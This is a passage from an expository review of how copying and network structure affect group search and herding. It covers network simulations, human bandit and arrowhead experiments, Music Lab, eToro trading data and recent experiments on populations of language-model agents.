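The experiment differs from Zollman's simulations in two important ways. Everyone had exactly three neighbours, so the experiment varied how far information had to travel but not how many people each player saw. It also paid players for all 15 rounds combined, which rewards finding a decent peak early, whereas Lazer and Friedman's claim was about the long run.

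*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) showed that changing the copying rule alone can produce both results. The paper simulated 100 agents searching for the best string of 15 digits over 200 time steps, on ten networks that included the eight from the experiment. Each agent looked at the solutions of three contacts and considered either the one with the highest payoff or the most common one, depending on the version of the simulation. It adopted that solution only if it had a higher payoff than its own, and otherwise tried changing one digit of its own solution.

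On rugged landscapes, groups did better in inefficient networks, which spread information slowly, when agents followed the best solution, and better in efficient networks when they followed the most common one. Following the best spreads a solution quickly, so a slow network keeps the group from settling too early. Following the majority spreads solutions slowly, and a fast network makes up for that. On a landscape with a single peak, every group eventually found it, and groups that followed the best solution found it fastest.

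The majority rule also beat the best-member rule in every network, despite the earlier finding that conformists lock in. Conformists in these networks copy the most common solution only if it pays more than their own. Often it doesn't, and then they search for themselves. The conformists who locked in moved to the popular restaurant whether or not it was better.

The players in the experiment may have copied this way. Barkoczi and Galesic note that players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared, but say they don't know exactly what rule the players used. Mason and Watts had a different explanation, that people copied only partially and inaccurately. Either kind of copying would leave enough variety for fast communication to be an advantage, and we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

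The best network also depends on whether agents copy one another or collaborate. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated 16 agents with different skills on a rugged landscape. An agent who copies moves to her best neighbour's position, while one who collaborates stays where she is and learns which nearby moves her neighbours' skills reveal. When agents only copied, a line, in which each agent has at most two neighbours, beat the complete network. When they only collaborated, the complete network did better. Copying, which brings agents to the same place, also made the best solution found by anyone in the group worse than if all had worked alone, though it raised the average member's payoff.

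### Language models on the same networks

He and colleagues also put 16 instances of an open-weight language model on the eight networks. By default, the instances chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first rounds, and the network made no significant difference. Adding one sentence that asked for a random first choice raised the average payoff by 9.44 points. With that sentence, groups on networks with shorter paths earned more, but the eight networks differed by less than three points.

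By the last round even this advantage was gone, because most instances had reached the same region. Instances copied neighbours in 77 to 86% of rounds, compared with 54% for people, and how much an instance copied had little to do with how much it earned. A network can slow the loss of variety only if the group has some variety to begin with. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) reports that, when every network starts with the same set of answers, the arrangement of links changes how quickly information spreads and diversity disappears in groups of language models.

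### Innovations that need two paths

In the problems so far, a group needs only one good option, but Derex and Boyd (2016) gave groups of six people a task in which they needed two. According to *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*, each player mixed potions from the same six ingredients, and successful mixtures became ingredients for better ones. Discoveries followed two separate paths, and players could make the most powerful potion only by combining the last products of both.

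In one condition, all six players saw one another's mixtures after each round. In the other, they worked in three pairs, which exchanged members twice, according to *Collective minds*. Only groups in this partially connected condition completed both paths and made the combination.

A simple calculation of our own illustrates why. Suppose that people who share everything settle on whichever of the two paths succeeds first, and that each path is equally likely to be first. A fully connected group then explores only one path. Three pairs working separately explore both paths three times out of four, and when they exchange members, someone who knows one path meets someone who knows the other. A group that settles on the worse option can therefore still know something the others need, whereas in the two-restaurant town it has only made a mistake.

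Groups need contact as well as separation. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports modelling in which an intermediate amount of connection worked best, because too much contact removed variety and too little kept ideas from being combined. It describes a possible real case among the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers who live in separate camps with occasional contact. They use 32 of the medicinal plants covered in one study, but no individual knew all of them.

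Less contact can also help in a task without two paths. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes a data science competition in which groups with inefficient networks found significantly better solutions than groups with efficient ones in every trial. So the human evidence is divided, and Mason and Watts's result probably doesn't carry over to every hard search.

### When less contact helps

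Reducing contact helps when a group would otherwise stop searching too soon and has enough time to make up for the slower start. Groups are most likely to stop too soon when early results are misleading or the problem has many local optima, the group is too small to include people who persist with other options, and members adopt the best result they can see without exploring. Less contact does harm when members already have the information and only need to pool it. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) reports the same distinction for simulated teams, with sparse networks suiting tasks that need varied search and dense ones suiting tasks that need pooled information.

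A group can also change its amount of contact over time. In Akçakır and colleagues' highly connected networks, agents got the benefits of both kinds of communication when they collaborated first and copied later. In the foraging model of *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity in group foraging* (2025), agents learn from others within a certain distance, and groups did best at distances that kept them in separate clusters early on and let the clusters merge as information accumulated.

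Separation may matter more once a group has settled. Heydari Fard, in *Challenging the Consensus*, found that clustering had a negligible effect in communities that were still searching, but a profound one when a minority clustered in response to a majority that had settled. The conformist diners from earlier show how this could work. When the better restaurant is twice as attractive (*g* = 2, *a* = 2), it gains customers only where more than a third of diners already eat there. Ten customers spread evenly through a town of 100 are below that threshold, and their number shrinks. If the same ten and ten others pay attention only to one another, half of this group starts at the better restaurant, and by our calculation practically all 20 are there within four rounds. The restaurant can then gain customers outside the group, but only among diners who see more than a third of their own contacts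 eating there.

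## What happens when people copy one another

The models predict what a group will do from how much its members copy, how strongly they follow the majority and how often they search. Experiments can measure all three in people. Some also show whether groups get stuck on bad options, though few have run long enough or with large enough groups to settle the question.

### One person among 120 computer agents

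Rendell's tournament suggested that copying works well because other agents have already discarded the worst options. *Interactive Restless Multi-armed Bandit Game and Swarm Intelligence Effect* (Yoshida, Hisakado and Mori, 2015) tested this on 67 people, mostly science students. Each played alone against 120 computer agents and chose among 100 arms with changing payoffs. In each of 100 scored rounds, a player could use one of up to three arms she remembered, search for a new one, or copy an arm that an agent had used in the previous round. Players earned money for finishing in the top 20 of 121.

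The researchers created four environments by varying how fast payoffs changed and how good a search was. A search revealed either one random arm, which paid 1.7 on average, or the best of ten random arms, which paid 9.6. For each environment they calculated what a player would earn if she could search but not copy, knew the rate of change and the average payoffs, and always made the best choice. A group that beats this benchmark has almost certainly gained something from copying.

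| Chance per round that a payoff changes | A search reveals | Average payoff of the human players | Above the search-only benchmark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | one random arm | 8.0 | yes |
| 0.1 | the best of ten | 11.1 | no |
| 0.2 | one random arm | 5.2 | yes |
| 0.2 | the best of ten | 6.7 | no |

People beat the benchmark only where copying was far better than searching. In the other two environments, copying may still have brought them closer to it, because real players didn't know the rate of change or the average payoffs and would probably have fallen short by searching alone.

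As in the tournament, players who spent many rounds learning earned less. In the first environment, a player who spent ten percentage points more of her rounds on learning earned about 1.1 less per round. The choice between copying and searching had a clear effect only in the third environment, where copiers did better.

The experiment tests whether copying benefits an individual, but it can't produce an echo chamber. The agents that players could copy had finished playing before the humans arrived, so they could not copy the players back. On average, the agents searched on 55% of their learning moves, and nothing the players did could reduce what the agents discovered.

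### Three players and one good arm

The three-player experiment of Nakayama and colleagues let people copy one another under the rules of the restaurant town. A search succeeded 10% of the time, a copy succeeded 80% of the time if another player knew the arm, and *q_C* was 0.2. Thirty-three students played in 11 groups for three half-hour sessions and could discuss strategy in the breaks. Each group earned 3 yen for every coin its members collected. In theory, a group would do best if everyone copied 23% of the time, but players who each maximised their own coins would settle at 34%.

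The median copying rate was 33% in the first session, 23% in the second and 25% in the third. Nakayama and colleagues also estimated the typical rate with a statistical model that allows for differences between groups. Their estimates were 24% for the second session and 26% for the third, and the range of plausible values excluded 34% in both.

The match is impressive but proves little, because players could hardly have noticed the difference in earnings between the two rates. By our calculation from the formulas, a player knows the good arm 36.3% of the time if everyone copies at 23%, and 35.6% of the time if everyone copies at 34%. Players knew a good arm 40%, 42% and 37% of the time in the three sessions, doing worst in the third even though they copied at close to the ideal rate. All three figures are above the theoretical maximum of 36.3% for fixed copying rates. Players may have timed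 their choices well, for example by searching after a copy had failed. The label on the copy button, "Cheat!", may also have put some of them off copying.

Each group shared its earnings, so players had no reason to free-ride. Nakayama and colleagues left a competitive version for future work.

### When people copy too little

Individually paid participants often copy less than would earn them the most, although models predict that self-interest would lead them to copy a lot. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* (Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues, 2015) lists experiments from Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden that found this, and reports a new one with 292 students.

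Each student designed a virtual arrowhead by choosing its height, width, thickness, shape and colour, and tested it on 30 hunts per season. Students were not told the best design. Seven other designs were better than any similar to them, so students could easily settle on a decent arrowhead and miss the best one. Before every hunt except the first of each season, students could see the scores of five demonstrators and copy one of them. The demonstrators had played the same game earlier without copying anyone.

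Students from a smaller city in mainland China copied about twice as often as British students. Chinese students in Britain and students in Hong Kong copied about as little as the British. We calculate from the regression results that British men copied on about 14% of hunts in the first season and mainland Chinese men on 26%. The figures for women were 19% and 33%. In the second season, students in all four groups who copied more scored higher relative to their best demonstrator.

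In the third season, the best designs changed three times without warning. In theory, people should copy less when old information goes out of date, but students in three of the four groups copied more, and the mainland Chinese students copied as much as before. The researchers suggest that people copy when they are uncertain. This is sensible if others know more, but after a change everyone is uncertain at once, and if they all copy one another, the population loses track of good options.

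Still, a reluctance to copy could be good for a group. The demonstrators in the arrowhead task never stopped searching, so copying them harmed nobody. In the restaurant town, however, self-interest leads people to copy far more often than is best for the group, so those who copy less than that help each other. If the 100 diners copied 80% of the time instead of 96.5%, we calculate that 64% of them would know the good restaurant, compared with 41%. But the experiments with larger groups suggest that the reluctance seen in the arrowhead task may not carry over to a town where people can see each other eating.

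In their 2026 review, Morishita and Suzuki report mixed evidence on whether people explore less in groups than alone. In several experiments, players who saw one another's results chose less randomly and tried uncertain options less often than when they played alone. This looks like free-riding, although the groups earned more. In another experiment, people who played alongside very exploratory partners explored more themselves.

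Morishita and Suzuki also ran an experiment in which people could choose whom to learn from. Most preferred partners who explored less, especially those who learned mainly from others' choices. Participants who learned mainly from others' payoffs tended to prefer more exploratory partners. Preferring less exploratory partners makes sense for someone who copies choices, because a partner's choices reveal what she thinks is best only when she isn't experimenting. But it also makes people less likely to learn from those who are most likely to discover something new.

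### Harder choices and larger groups

Conformists lock in more easily than proportional copiers, so it matters how strongly people follow a majority. Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019) ran an online experiment with 699 people, reported in *Social learning strategies regulate the wisdom and madness of interactive crowds*. They varied the difficulty of the task and the size of the group, and used each person's choices to infer how that person learned. They found that people conformed more when the task was harder and copied more when the group was larger, so large groups facing a hard task were likely to herd. Small groups, and groups facing easier tasks, where other people were more often right, could benefit from their members' combined knowledge.

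A choice is hard when the options are nearly equal. In the conformist model, this raises the share of users the better option needs before it can take over. People also conform more when a choice is hard, which raises that share further.

People in larger groups can reasonably copy more, because a larger group needs a smaller share of its members to search. The extra copying becomes dangerous when people also conform, because a large group of conformists almost never crosses the threshold by luck.

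### The same songs in eight worlds

A real market happens only once, so nobody can tell whether its winner would win again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this by running the same market many times. Researchers often call the experiment Music Lab, after its website. The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, saw a list of 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to any song, rate it and then download it.

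The researchers randomly sent some participants to an independent world, where they saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others went to one of eight worlds that also showed how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, so the eight worlds differed only by chance. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent world.

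In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent world. They were also less predictable, with a song's share of downloads varying more from one world to another than between random halves of the independent world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise almost any result was possible. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to a stronger social signal, but a song at the top of a list probably attracts listeners whatever its download count, so part of the increase may come from list position.

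These results match the models in which early luck decides which of several similar options becomes popular, but they are weaker evidence of lock-in. All 48 songs stayed on the page, so participants could still find the unpopular ones, whereas diners who copy one another stop noticing an empty restaurant. We also can't tell whether a mediocre song would have stayed on top, because each world had only about 800 participants on average.

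Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that mismatches between popularity and quality usually correct themselves. A worse option's popularity may lead some people to choose it, but if its share among newcomers is lower than its share so far, its lead shrinks. Van de Rijt tested this in a new experiment with enough participants to continue each trial until popularity settled. The better option ended up dominant in every trial.

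Correction can be very slow when old downloads stay in the count. Suppose a worse song has 60 of the first 100 downloads, a better one has the other 40, and each newcomer picks the worse song with a probability equal to 90% of its current share, which is 54% at first. By our calculation, the better song catches up after about 620 total downloads. If the probability is 95% of the share, it takes about 3,800. An experiment with a few hundred participants might therefore record a lock-in even though the population was already slowly correcting itself.

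If newcomers choose the worse option at least as often as its current share, that share will not fall. Conformists do this when the better option's share is below its threshold. Van de Rijt concludes that anyone who blames social influence for the lasting success of mediocre bestsellers must explain why popularity influences choices so strongly in those cases. Hard choices are a good place to look for such strong influence, since Toyokawa and colleagues found the most conformity there.

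### Traders who copy traders

The eToro platform offers evidence on a much larger scale, with real money. Users could see one another's trades and results, copy a single trade, or "mirror" another user, so that the platform automatically repeated all of that user's trades.

Pentland's claim that traders can fall into echo chambers is based on almost 10 million euro/dollar trades from 2011. He and his colleagues plotted each trader's return against the diversity of the ideas the trader picked up from others. Traders who followed a varied set of people earned returns 30% higher than those of both isolated traders and traders in dense copying loops.

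This is a correlation, and it could have other explanations. Traders who seek out varied contacts may also be more careful or more experienced, and those who lose money may turn to copying afterwards. Changing the network and measuring the effect on returns would be more convincing. Pentland reports doing this with small incentives that encouraged isolated traders to connect with others and tightly connected ones to look outside their group. He says the profitability of social trades rose by more than six percentage points, roughly doubling. But he describes no control group, and he and a colleague had founded a company to apply the same idea to other networks.

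*Decoding Social Influence and the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Pan, Altshuler and Pentland, 2012), an earlier paper on the platform, analysed 5.8 million trades from August 2010 to January 2012. Only 16% of users made a profit, but mirrored euro/dollar trades had a small positive return on average and did better than trades people made on their own. The crowd was good at finding the very best traders, as mirroring the ten most followed did about as well as mirroring the ten with the highest past returns. Mirroring the 50 most followed did clearly worse than mirroring the 50 with the highest returns, and among the 300 most followed, follower rank had little to do with returns except at the very top. Pan and colleagues compare this with Music Lab, where the best songs usually did well but the success of the rest was unpredictable.

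By 2013, copying was no longer profitable. Joseph and colleagues, including Pentland, studied 164,634 traders from April to October of that year. About 73% of them mirrored someone. These copiers lost an average of 0.11% per trade, while the others roughly broke even. Poor traders may be more likely to copy, but that isn't the whole explanation, because copiers lost 0.61% on mirrored trades and only 0.07% on their own. The two studies cover different currencies and average returns differently, so we can't tell how much the platform itself changed. Still, a sweet spot found in one year's data may not exist in another's.

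Joseph and colleagues also estimated what makes people choose a trader to copy. On a common scale, popularity had a coefficient of 15.7 and the past month's performance had a coefficient of 0.34. The gap probably overstates how much people care about popularity, because the popularity coefficient also reflects how visible traders are. The researchers compared each trader someone chose with another trader that person wasn't mirroring. Many of those others may never have appeared on the chooser's screen, and popular traders are much easier to find. Whether the cause is preference or visibility, a trader who becomes popular tends to stay popular whatever her recent results.

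Traders who often changed whom they mirrored did better than those who kept the same few people. This fits the idea that people should keep exploring, here among sources rather than options, but it is again a correlation. In a simulation by Joseph and colleagues, reducing the weight traders gave to popularity relative to performance by 10% improved average returns by 6.6%. The simulated traders have good and bad spells that last for a while, so recent performance is a useful guide. In the real data, the researchers found that past performance did not predict future performance. If that is right, copying last month's winners would not help much.

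This is also why eToro is an awkward test of the lock-in models. In those models, some options stay better than others for long enough to be worth finding. If few traders have lasting skill, there may be no better option for the crowd to miss, and its losses come from costs and bad trades rather than from failing to search.

### Ten managers and ten groups of candidates

Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, built a bandit task in which the experimenters control which option is better. They recruited 2,000 people online to play hiring managers in networks of ten. In each of 50 rounds, every manager hired from one of ten groups of candidates, which differed only in the colour of their icons, and learned whether the hire succeeded. Successful hires raised the manager's pay. Some managers saw only their own results, while others saw the choices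 and results of all ten managers in their network.

Gao and Bai also varied whether the groups differed in success rate. When they did, and one group was the best, managers who shared results earned 17% more than those who worked alone. When all ten groups were equally good, sharing didn't raise earnings but did concentrate hiring. In more than 78% of trials, a single group received over half of the hires in the last round. If ten managers chose at random, this would happen about once in 700 trials (our calculation). Gao and Bai used entropy to measure how evenly managers spread their hires. Entropy is highest when every group gets the same number, and sharing cut it by 48.5%. By our calculation, that is like hiring evenly from three groups instead of eight or nine.

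Gao and Bai simulated the same market with ideal learners who update their beliefs correctly and explore sensibly. These learners had no prejudice, but they also concentrated their hires when they shared results, because one early run of good hires in the shared record made the same group look best to everybody. Optimistic starting beliefs and more exploratory ways of choosing weakened the effect but didn't remove it. *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, a preprint with a very similar design, reports the same pattern among hiring professionals.

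Part of the contrast between the two conditions comes from how the study measures concentration. A manager working alone may also settle on one colour, but ten managers with separate records will often settle on different colours, so their combined hiring looks even. The experiment shows most clearly that people who share results make the same choices.

When all the groups are equally good, this doesn't count as lock-in, because there is no better group to miss. The managers lose nothing, and the harm falls on the candidates nobody hires. But if a neglected group later became the best, managers who had all stopped hiring from it couldn't tell. Gao and Bai kept success rates constant, so their results don't show how long such a market would take to recover. For the version with one best group, they report averages but not how often a network settled on the wrong group, which is the probability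 that Banihashem and colleagues' theorem concerns.

### Predictions without a test

These experiments test predictions about individuals better than predictions about whole populations. We know that people gain from copying when searching is unproductive, and that groups with a shared record tend to make the same choices. It is much less clear whether a human group would search so little that it no longer knew which options were good.

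The existing games can't show such a collapse. In Yoshida and colleagues' game, the computer agents kept searching whatever the players did. In the three-player game, we calculate that nobody would know the good arm about 48% of the time even at the copying rate that is best for the group, because three people make few discoveries. At the higher copying rate that self-interest produces, the figure rises only to 52%.

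Larger groups would give a clearer test of free-riding. With ten diners in the restaurant town, self-interest already lowers the informed share from 42% to 35%, a difference big enough for players to respond to and researchers to measure.

None of these experiments tests Mori and colleagues' phase transition either. A test would need many good arms and populations of very different sizes.

Experimenters can't easily control how often people copy, but they can move the transition by making searches easier or harder. Suppose people copy a quarter of the time and copying succeeds 80% of the time. If half of all searches succeed, the transition is at a copying rate of 38%, so the population is below it, and making the population a hundred times larger should reduce the fluctuations in the share of informed people by 90%. If only one search in ten succeeds, the transition is at 11%, so the population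 is above it, and by our calculation the same increase should reduce the fluctuations by only 58%. An experiment would probably need thousands of players at once to tell these two results apart, far more than were in any single group in the bandit games above.

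## What happens when language models copy one another

Researchers can run thousands of language-model agents at once for far less than it would cost to recruit as many people. They can also run the same population with and without letting agents see their peers' choices, while holding everything else equal. Two studies from autumn 2026 do this on a large scale, one using a bandit task and the other rerunning Music Lab.

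### Ten agents and 25 arms

Jha and colleagues had ten agents running on the same model play a 25-armed bandit for 100 rounds. They drew each arm's average payoff from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and kept it fixed, but individual payoffs varied randomly around that average. In each round, an agent could choose one peer and see which arm that peer had pulled in the previous round and what it had earned. The agent then pulled an arm and kept the payoff. Solo populations played the same bandits but could not see peers.

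Agents could look at a peer without using up a round, unlike in Rendell's tournament, but doing so used tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. Each agent could write up to 4,096 tokens per round, including its reasoning, and earned nothing if it ran out before choosing an arm.

The researchers first confirmed that watching peers can increase earnings in this game. They wrote a simple program that applies the upper confidence bound rule twice, once to decide whether to watch a peer and which one, and once to choose an arm. Over 100 rounds, it earned 25.7 more per agent than the same rule without peers, mainly because it found good arms sooner. Its advantage persisted when payoffs changed every 25 rounds but weakened when they changed every ten.

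The benefit of watching peers differed among three language models. The table compares populations that could watch peers with solo populations of the same model.

| Model | Reward per round at equal token cost | Total reward over 100 rounds | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 (± 0.33) | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 (± 0.34) | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 (± 0.45) | −20.7% | −52% |

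The ranges are one standard error either way. After Jha and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, the only reliable difference in the table was GPT-OSS's lower reward per token. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that watching did not clearly help these models, but weaker evidence that it hurt all of them.

### How good copies can go with a poor search

GPT-OSS agents chose well when they copied. Jha and colleagues looked at every pull of a copied arm by an agent that had also found at least one arm itself. In 93.2% of these pulls, the copied arm had a higher average payoff than the best arm the agent had found. But GPT-OSS populations that could watch peers tried far fewer arms than solo populations.

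Both can be true because the 93.2% comes from comparing a copied arm with what one agent has found, while the population's loss depends on arms nobody has tried. Suppose a single pull reveals an arm's payoff, ten agents each try a different arm, and nine of them then copy the agent with the best one. Every copier gains, but 15 of the 25 arms are still untried, so there is a 60% chance that the best arm is among them. By our calculation, the agents earn 2.93 per round on average, while the best of the 25 arms yields 3.82. If each had tried one more new arm before copying, they would earn 3.60.

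The 93.2% is also measured against a low bar, because an agent that starts copying early has found few arms itself, and the best of one or two is easy to beat.

Free-riding can't fully explain this, although it looks like the free-riding in Rogers' paradox. Suppose nobody else in the example will search again. An agent that tries one more arm loses about 1.9 in that round, because an untried arm gives a reward of 1 on average. But it also raises its expected reward by about 0.09 in every later round, which adds up to more than 8 over the rest of the game (our calculation). A purely selfish agent would therefore keep searching for a while, unless it expected others to do so.

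A narrower search did not always lower rewards. In another version of the game, the options were points on a continuous line, so agents could never run out of new ones. When agents could watch peers, all three models discovered fewer options, but GPT-OSS agents earned about 0.8 more per round. That gain almost disappeared when payoffs changed every 25 rounds, which fits the restless-bandit models.

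### Forcing agents to search

Jha and colleagues then tried to fix the narrow search. On a random 15% of turns, they stopped agents from watching peers and required them to pull an arm they had neither pulled nor seen. GPT-OSS populations that could watch peers then used about 1.3 more distinct arms, but no model gained a reliable advantage over solo agents under the same rule.

With Ministral, forced search raised solo agents' average reward by 1.03 per round, compared with 0.33 for agents that could watch peers. Part of the difference may be due to unfinished turns, since the share of completed pulls fell by 12 percentage points among agents that could watch peers and by under four among solo agents. The solo agents' gain also means that they had been searching too little even without copying.

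Some Qwen agents also used up their tokens while deciding whom to watch, so agents that could watch peers pulled an arm in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for solo agents. Reserving half of the tokens for the pull largely fixed this. Qwen and Ministral populations then gained slightly from watching, while GPT-OSS populations still did worse than solo agents.

Other experiments also suggest that language models commit too early on their own. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent handed arithmetic questions to either of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time, the same odds as for the harbour and mill restaurants. In each 50-round run, the agent saw each peer's record so far. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, and in many of the 30 runs it was the worse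 one. The upper confidence bound rule mostly chose the better peer. In larger tests, prompting agents to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than choosing peers at random, but a formal rule with a bonus for uncertainty improved results.

How often agents copy may matter less than how they use what they see. In He and colleagues' map-search experiment, programs that estimated the whole landscape and explicitly weighed exploration copied neighbours in about 75% of rounds, almost as often as the language models. These programs came within a point of the best possible payoff in 91 to 99% of games. The language models did so in 25 to 54% of games by default, and in 62 to 76% when the prompt told them to start at random places.

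Jha and colleagues ran their bandit experiments on small models, with 14 to 20 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). Each population consisted of copies of one model, and mixed populations or larger models might search more widely. Peers always appeared in the same order, so an apparent preference for a certain peer could be a preference for the top of the list.

### Copying written skills

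In the bandit, agents could copy an arm but not improve it. Jha and colleagues also ran an experiment in which agents could revise what they copied. These agents copied skill files, which are written instructions that a model reads before a task. The tasks came from a test in which each answer has to meet several requirements that a computer can check. Each population had five agents, which started with the same skill file. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise one of its files, test one on 100 practice tasks, copy the file a peer had just used, or do none of these. The researchers ran six populations per condition and measured accuracy as the share of 200 new tasks on which the answer met every requirement.

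In tests with two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, populations that could copy scored higher than solo populations at equal token usage, by 0.14 percentage points with GPT-OSS and 0.98 points with GLM. Neither difference was statistically significant.

GPT-OSS agents copied in 36% of rounds and used about a third fewer tokens for learning than solo agents, without a clear change in accuracy. Some of this reduction comes from the experiment's design, because agents had to test a revised file on all 100 practice tasks, while a copied file came with its score. GLM agents copied in only 8% of rounds. They were 1.3 points more accurate than solo agents on average over the course of learning, but solo agents had nearly caught up by the end.

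Agents also built on one another's work. By the last round, 83% of the skill files in use among GPT-OSS agents, and 57% among GLM agents, had been revised, copied by another agent, and then revised again. But nearly all these files came from a few early versions. On average, the five files in use in a GPT-OSS population descended from one first revision of the starting file, compared with 4.8 in solo populations. For GLM, the figures were 2.3 and 5.

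This is the same narrowing as in the bandit, but there is less evidence that it did harm. Files with a common ancestor can differ a lot after several revisions, and the populations that shared files ended up about as accurate as those that did not. Any harm might show up only if the tasks changed, or if the early version lacked something that later revisions could not easily add. The experiment did not test either case.

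The timing of copying also mattered. When the researchers gave each GLM agent four chances to copy, agents that copied at intervals throughout learning finished 2.4 points above those that used all four chances in the first ten rounds. Early copiers more often received the unrevised starting file because their peers had not had time to improve it. Similarly, the simulated agents of Akçakır and colleagues did best when they copied late.

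Simple rules for when to copy did better. One program chose at random between revising a file and copying a peer's. It used more than 75% fewer learning tokens than a program that only revised its own files, and its final accuracy was within about one percentage point. At equal cost, GLM agents under the random rule scored 1.6 points higher than those that only revised. This is the clearest advantage for copying in the experiment, although the statistical test was not corrected for the many other comparisons. A more sophisticated rule for choosing which peer to copy had no clear advantage over the random one.

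Another experiment suggests that watching peers is most useful when agents can't try the alternatives themselves. Agents scheduled jobs using one of eight ready-made procedures. Those that could copy had a clear advantage over solo agents that had to keep their starting procedure, but most of that advantage disappeared when solo agents could try all eight.

### Music Lab with 168,480 agents

Agents in the bandit and skill experiments had a measurable goal. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) instead studied popularity by repeating the Music Lab experiment with 13 models and 12,960 agents per model. They gave each agent an age, a gender, a country and favourite kinds of music.

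The researchers generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have read about them in training. An agent saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. The researchers ran 17 separate worlds for each model. In one, 1,440 agents saw no information about earlier choices. In eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order. In eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size, agents also saw these counts, but with the titles in order of popularity.

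Hashemi and colleagues measured herding with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when each song has the same share of recommendations as in the independent world and grows as the shares move apart. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of the original human participants under weak influence and four times under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while the divergence of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, was more than eight times the human level.

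They also compared the eight worlds with one another, as Salganik and colleagues had. Under weak influence, a song's share varied more between worlds for every model than for people. Under strong influence, it varied slightly less for three models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) than for people.

For some models, the first few agents largely determined which songs became popular. With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the correlation between a song's share among the first 30 agents and its share among all later agents was 0.998. The correlation between a song's popularity in these worlds and its appeal in the independent world was only 0.12. For people under strong influence, these correlations were 0.72 and 0.56.

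Van de Rijt's argument that popularity gradually corrects itself held for people but not consistently for the models. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked which half agreed better with the independent world. Among people, the later half agreed better in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the models, agreement sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and the average change under strong influence was about zero. With only 720 agents, a world may be too short to rule out a slow correction.

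The order of the list probably explains little of the models' herding. Under weak influence the order was random, so it could not favour any song. In the independent worlds, most models chose about equally often from every position, whereas people strongly preferred the top. Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four reduced the herding but did not remove it.

The comparison with people is loose. The models read lyrics instead of listening, always tried four songs, and recommended songs instead of downloading them. Agents running on the same model also have similar tastes. Even without social information, the models' recommendations were much more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and say a matched experiment with people is needed.

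No song in this experiment was objectively the best, so these worlds can't lock in on an inferior option in the way the bandit models describe. The independent world shows what a model recommends without influence, but those recommendations may be a poor guide to quality when the model judges a song by its words.

### Whether more capable models herd less

In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, more capable models herded less. The researchers measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. Their models ranged from 1 (Gemma 3 4B) to 48 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The rank correlation between this score and divergence from the independent world was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second figure narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing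 before they answer, herded less on average than the others. But they also had much higher scores, so with 13 models the experiment can't show whether reasoning or general capability explains the difference.

The relationship may not hold for other kinds of influence. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), groups of 20 agents discussed a norm, such as a rule that everyone must work in the office five days a week. The prompts told 16 of the agents that they privately opposed the norm but wanted to fit in. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these opponents spoke neutrally or in favour of it. GPT-4o mini conformed least, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 conformed in about 90% of cases, roughly the reverse of their places in the music experiment. When YS removed both the wish to fit in and the claim that others supported the norm from the prompts, the range was still 52% to 92%.

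These agents had a fixed opinion and chose whether to voice it, whereas the music agents used the counts to form an opinion. A model could be good at weighing evidence from others and still avoid open disagreement. For seven of the eight models, once a group had conformed, opposition rose substantially in at most 26% of discussions after one agent objected openly.

There is also some evidence that larger models herd more. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), agents judged applications one after another. Agents running on models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected errors less than 0.1% of the time. Agreement alone is weak evidence of copying, because agents on the same model may reach the same decision independently. The near absence of corrections is more worrying. Size is not the same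 as capability, so this result doesn't directly contradict the one from the music experiment.

The most capable models still conform under some conditions. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models tested moved towards other participants' answers when these were close to their own, but that answers far from their own had almost no effect. If this carries over to choices between options, strong models would be most likely to follow the crowd when the options are nearly equal, as Toyokawa and colleagues found for people.

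### Shares and head counts

A crowd's effect also depends on whether models respond to its relative or absolute size. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) found in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* that AI agents copied each option roughly in proportion to its share of what was visible.

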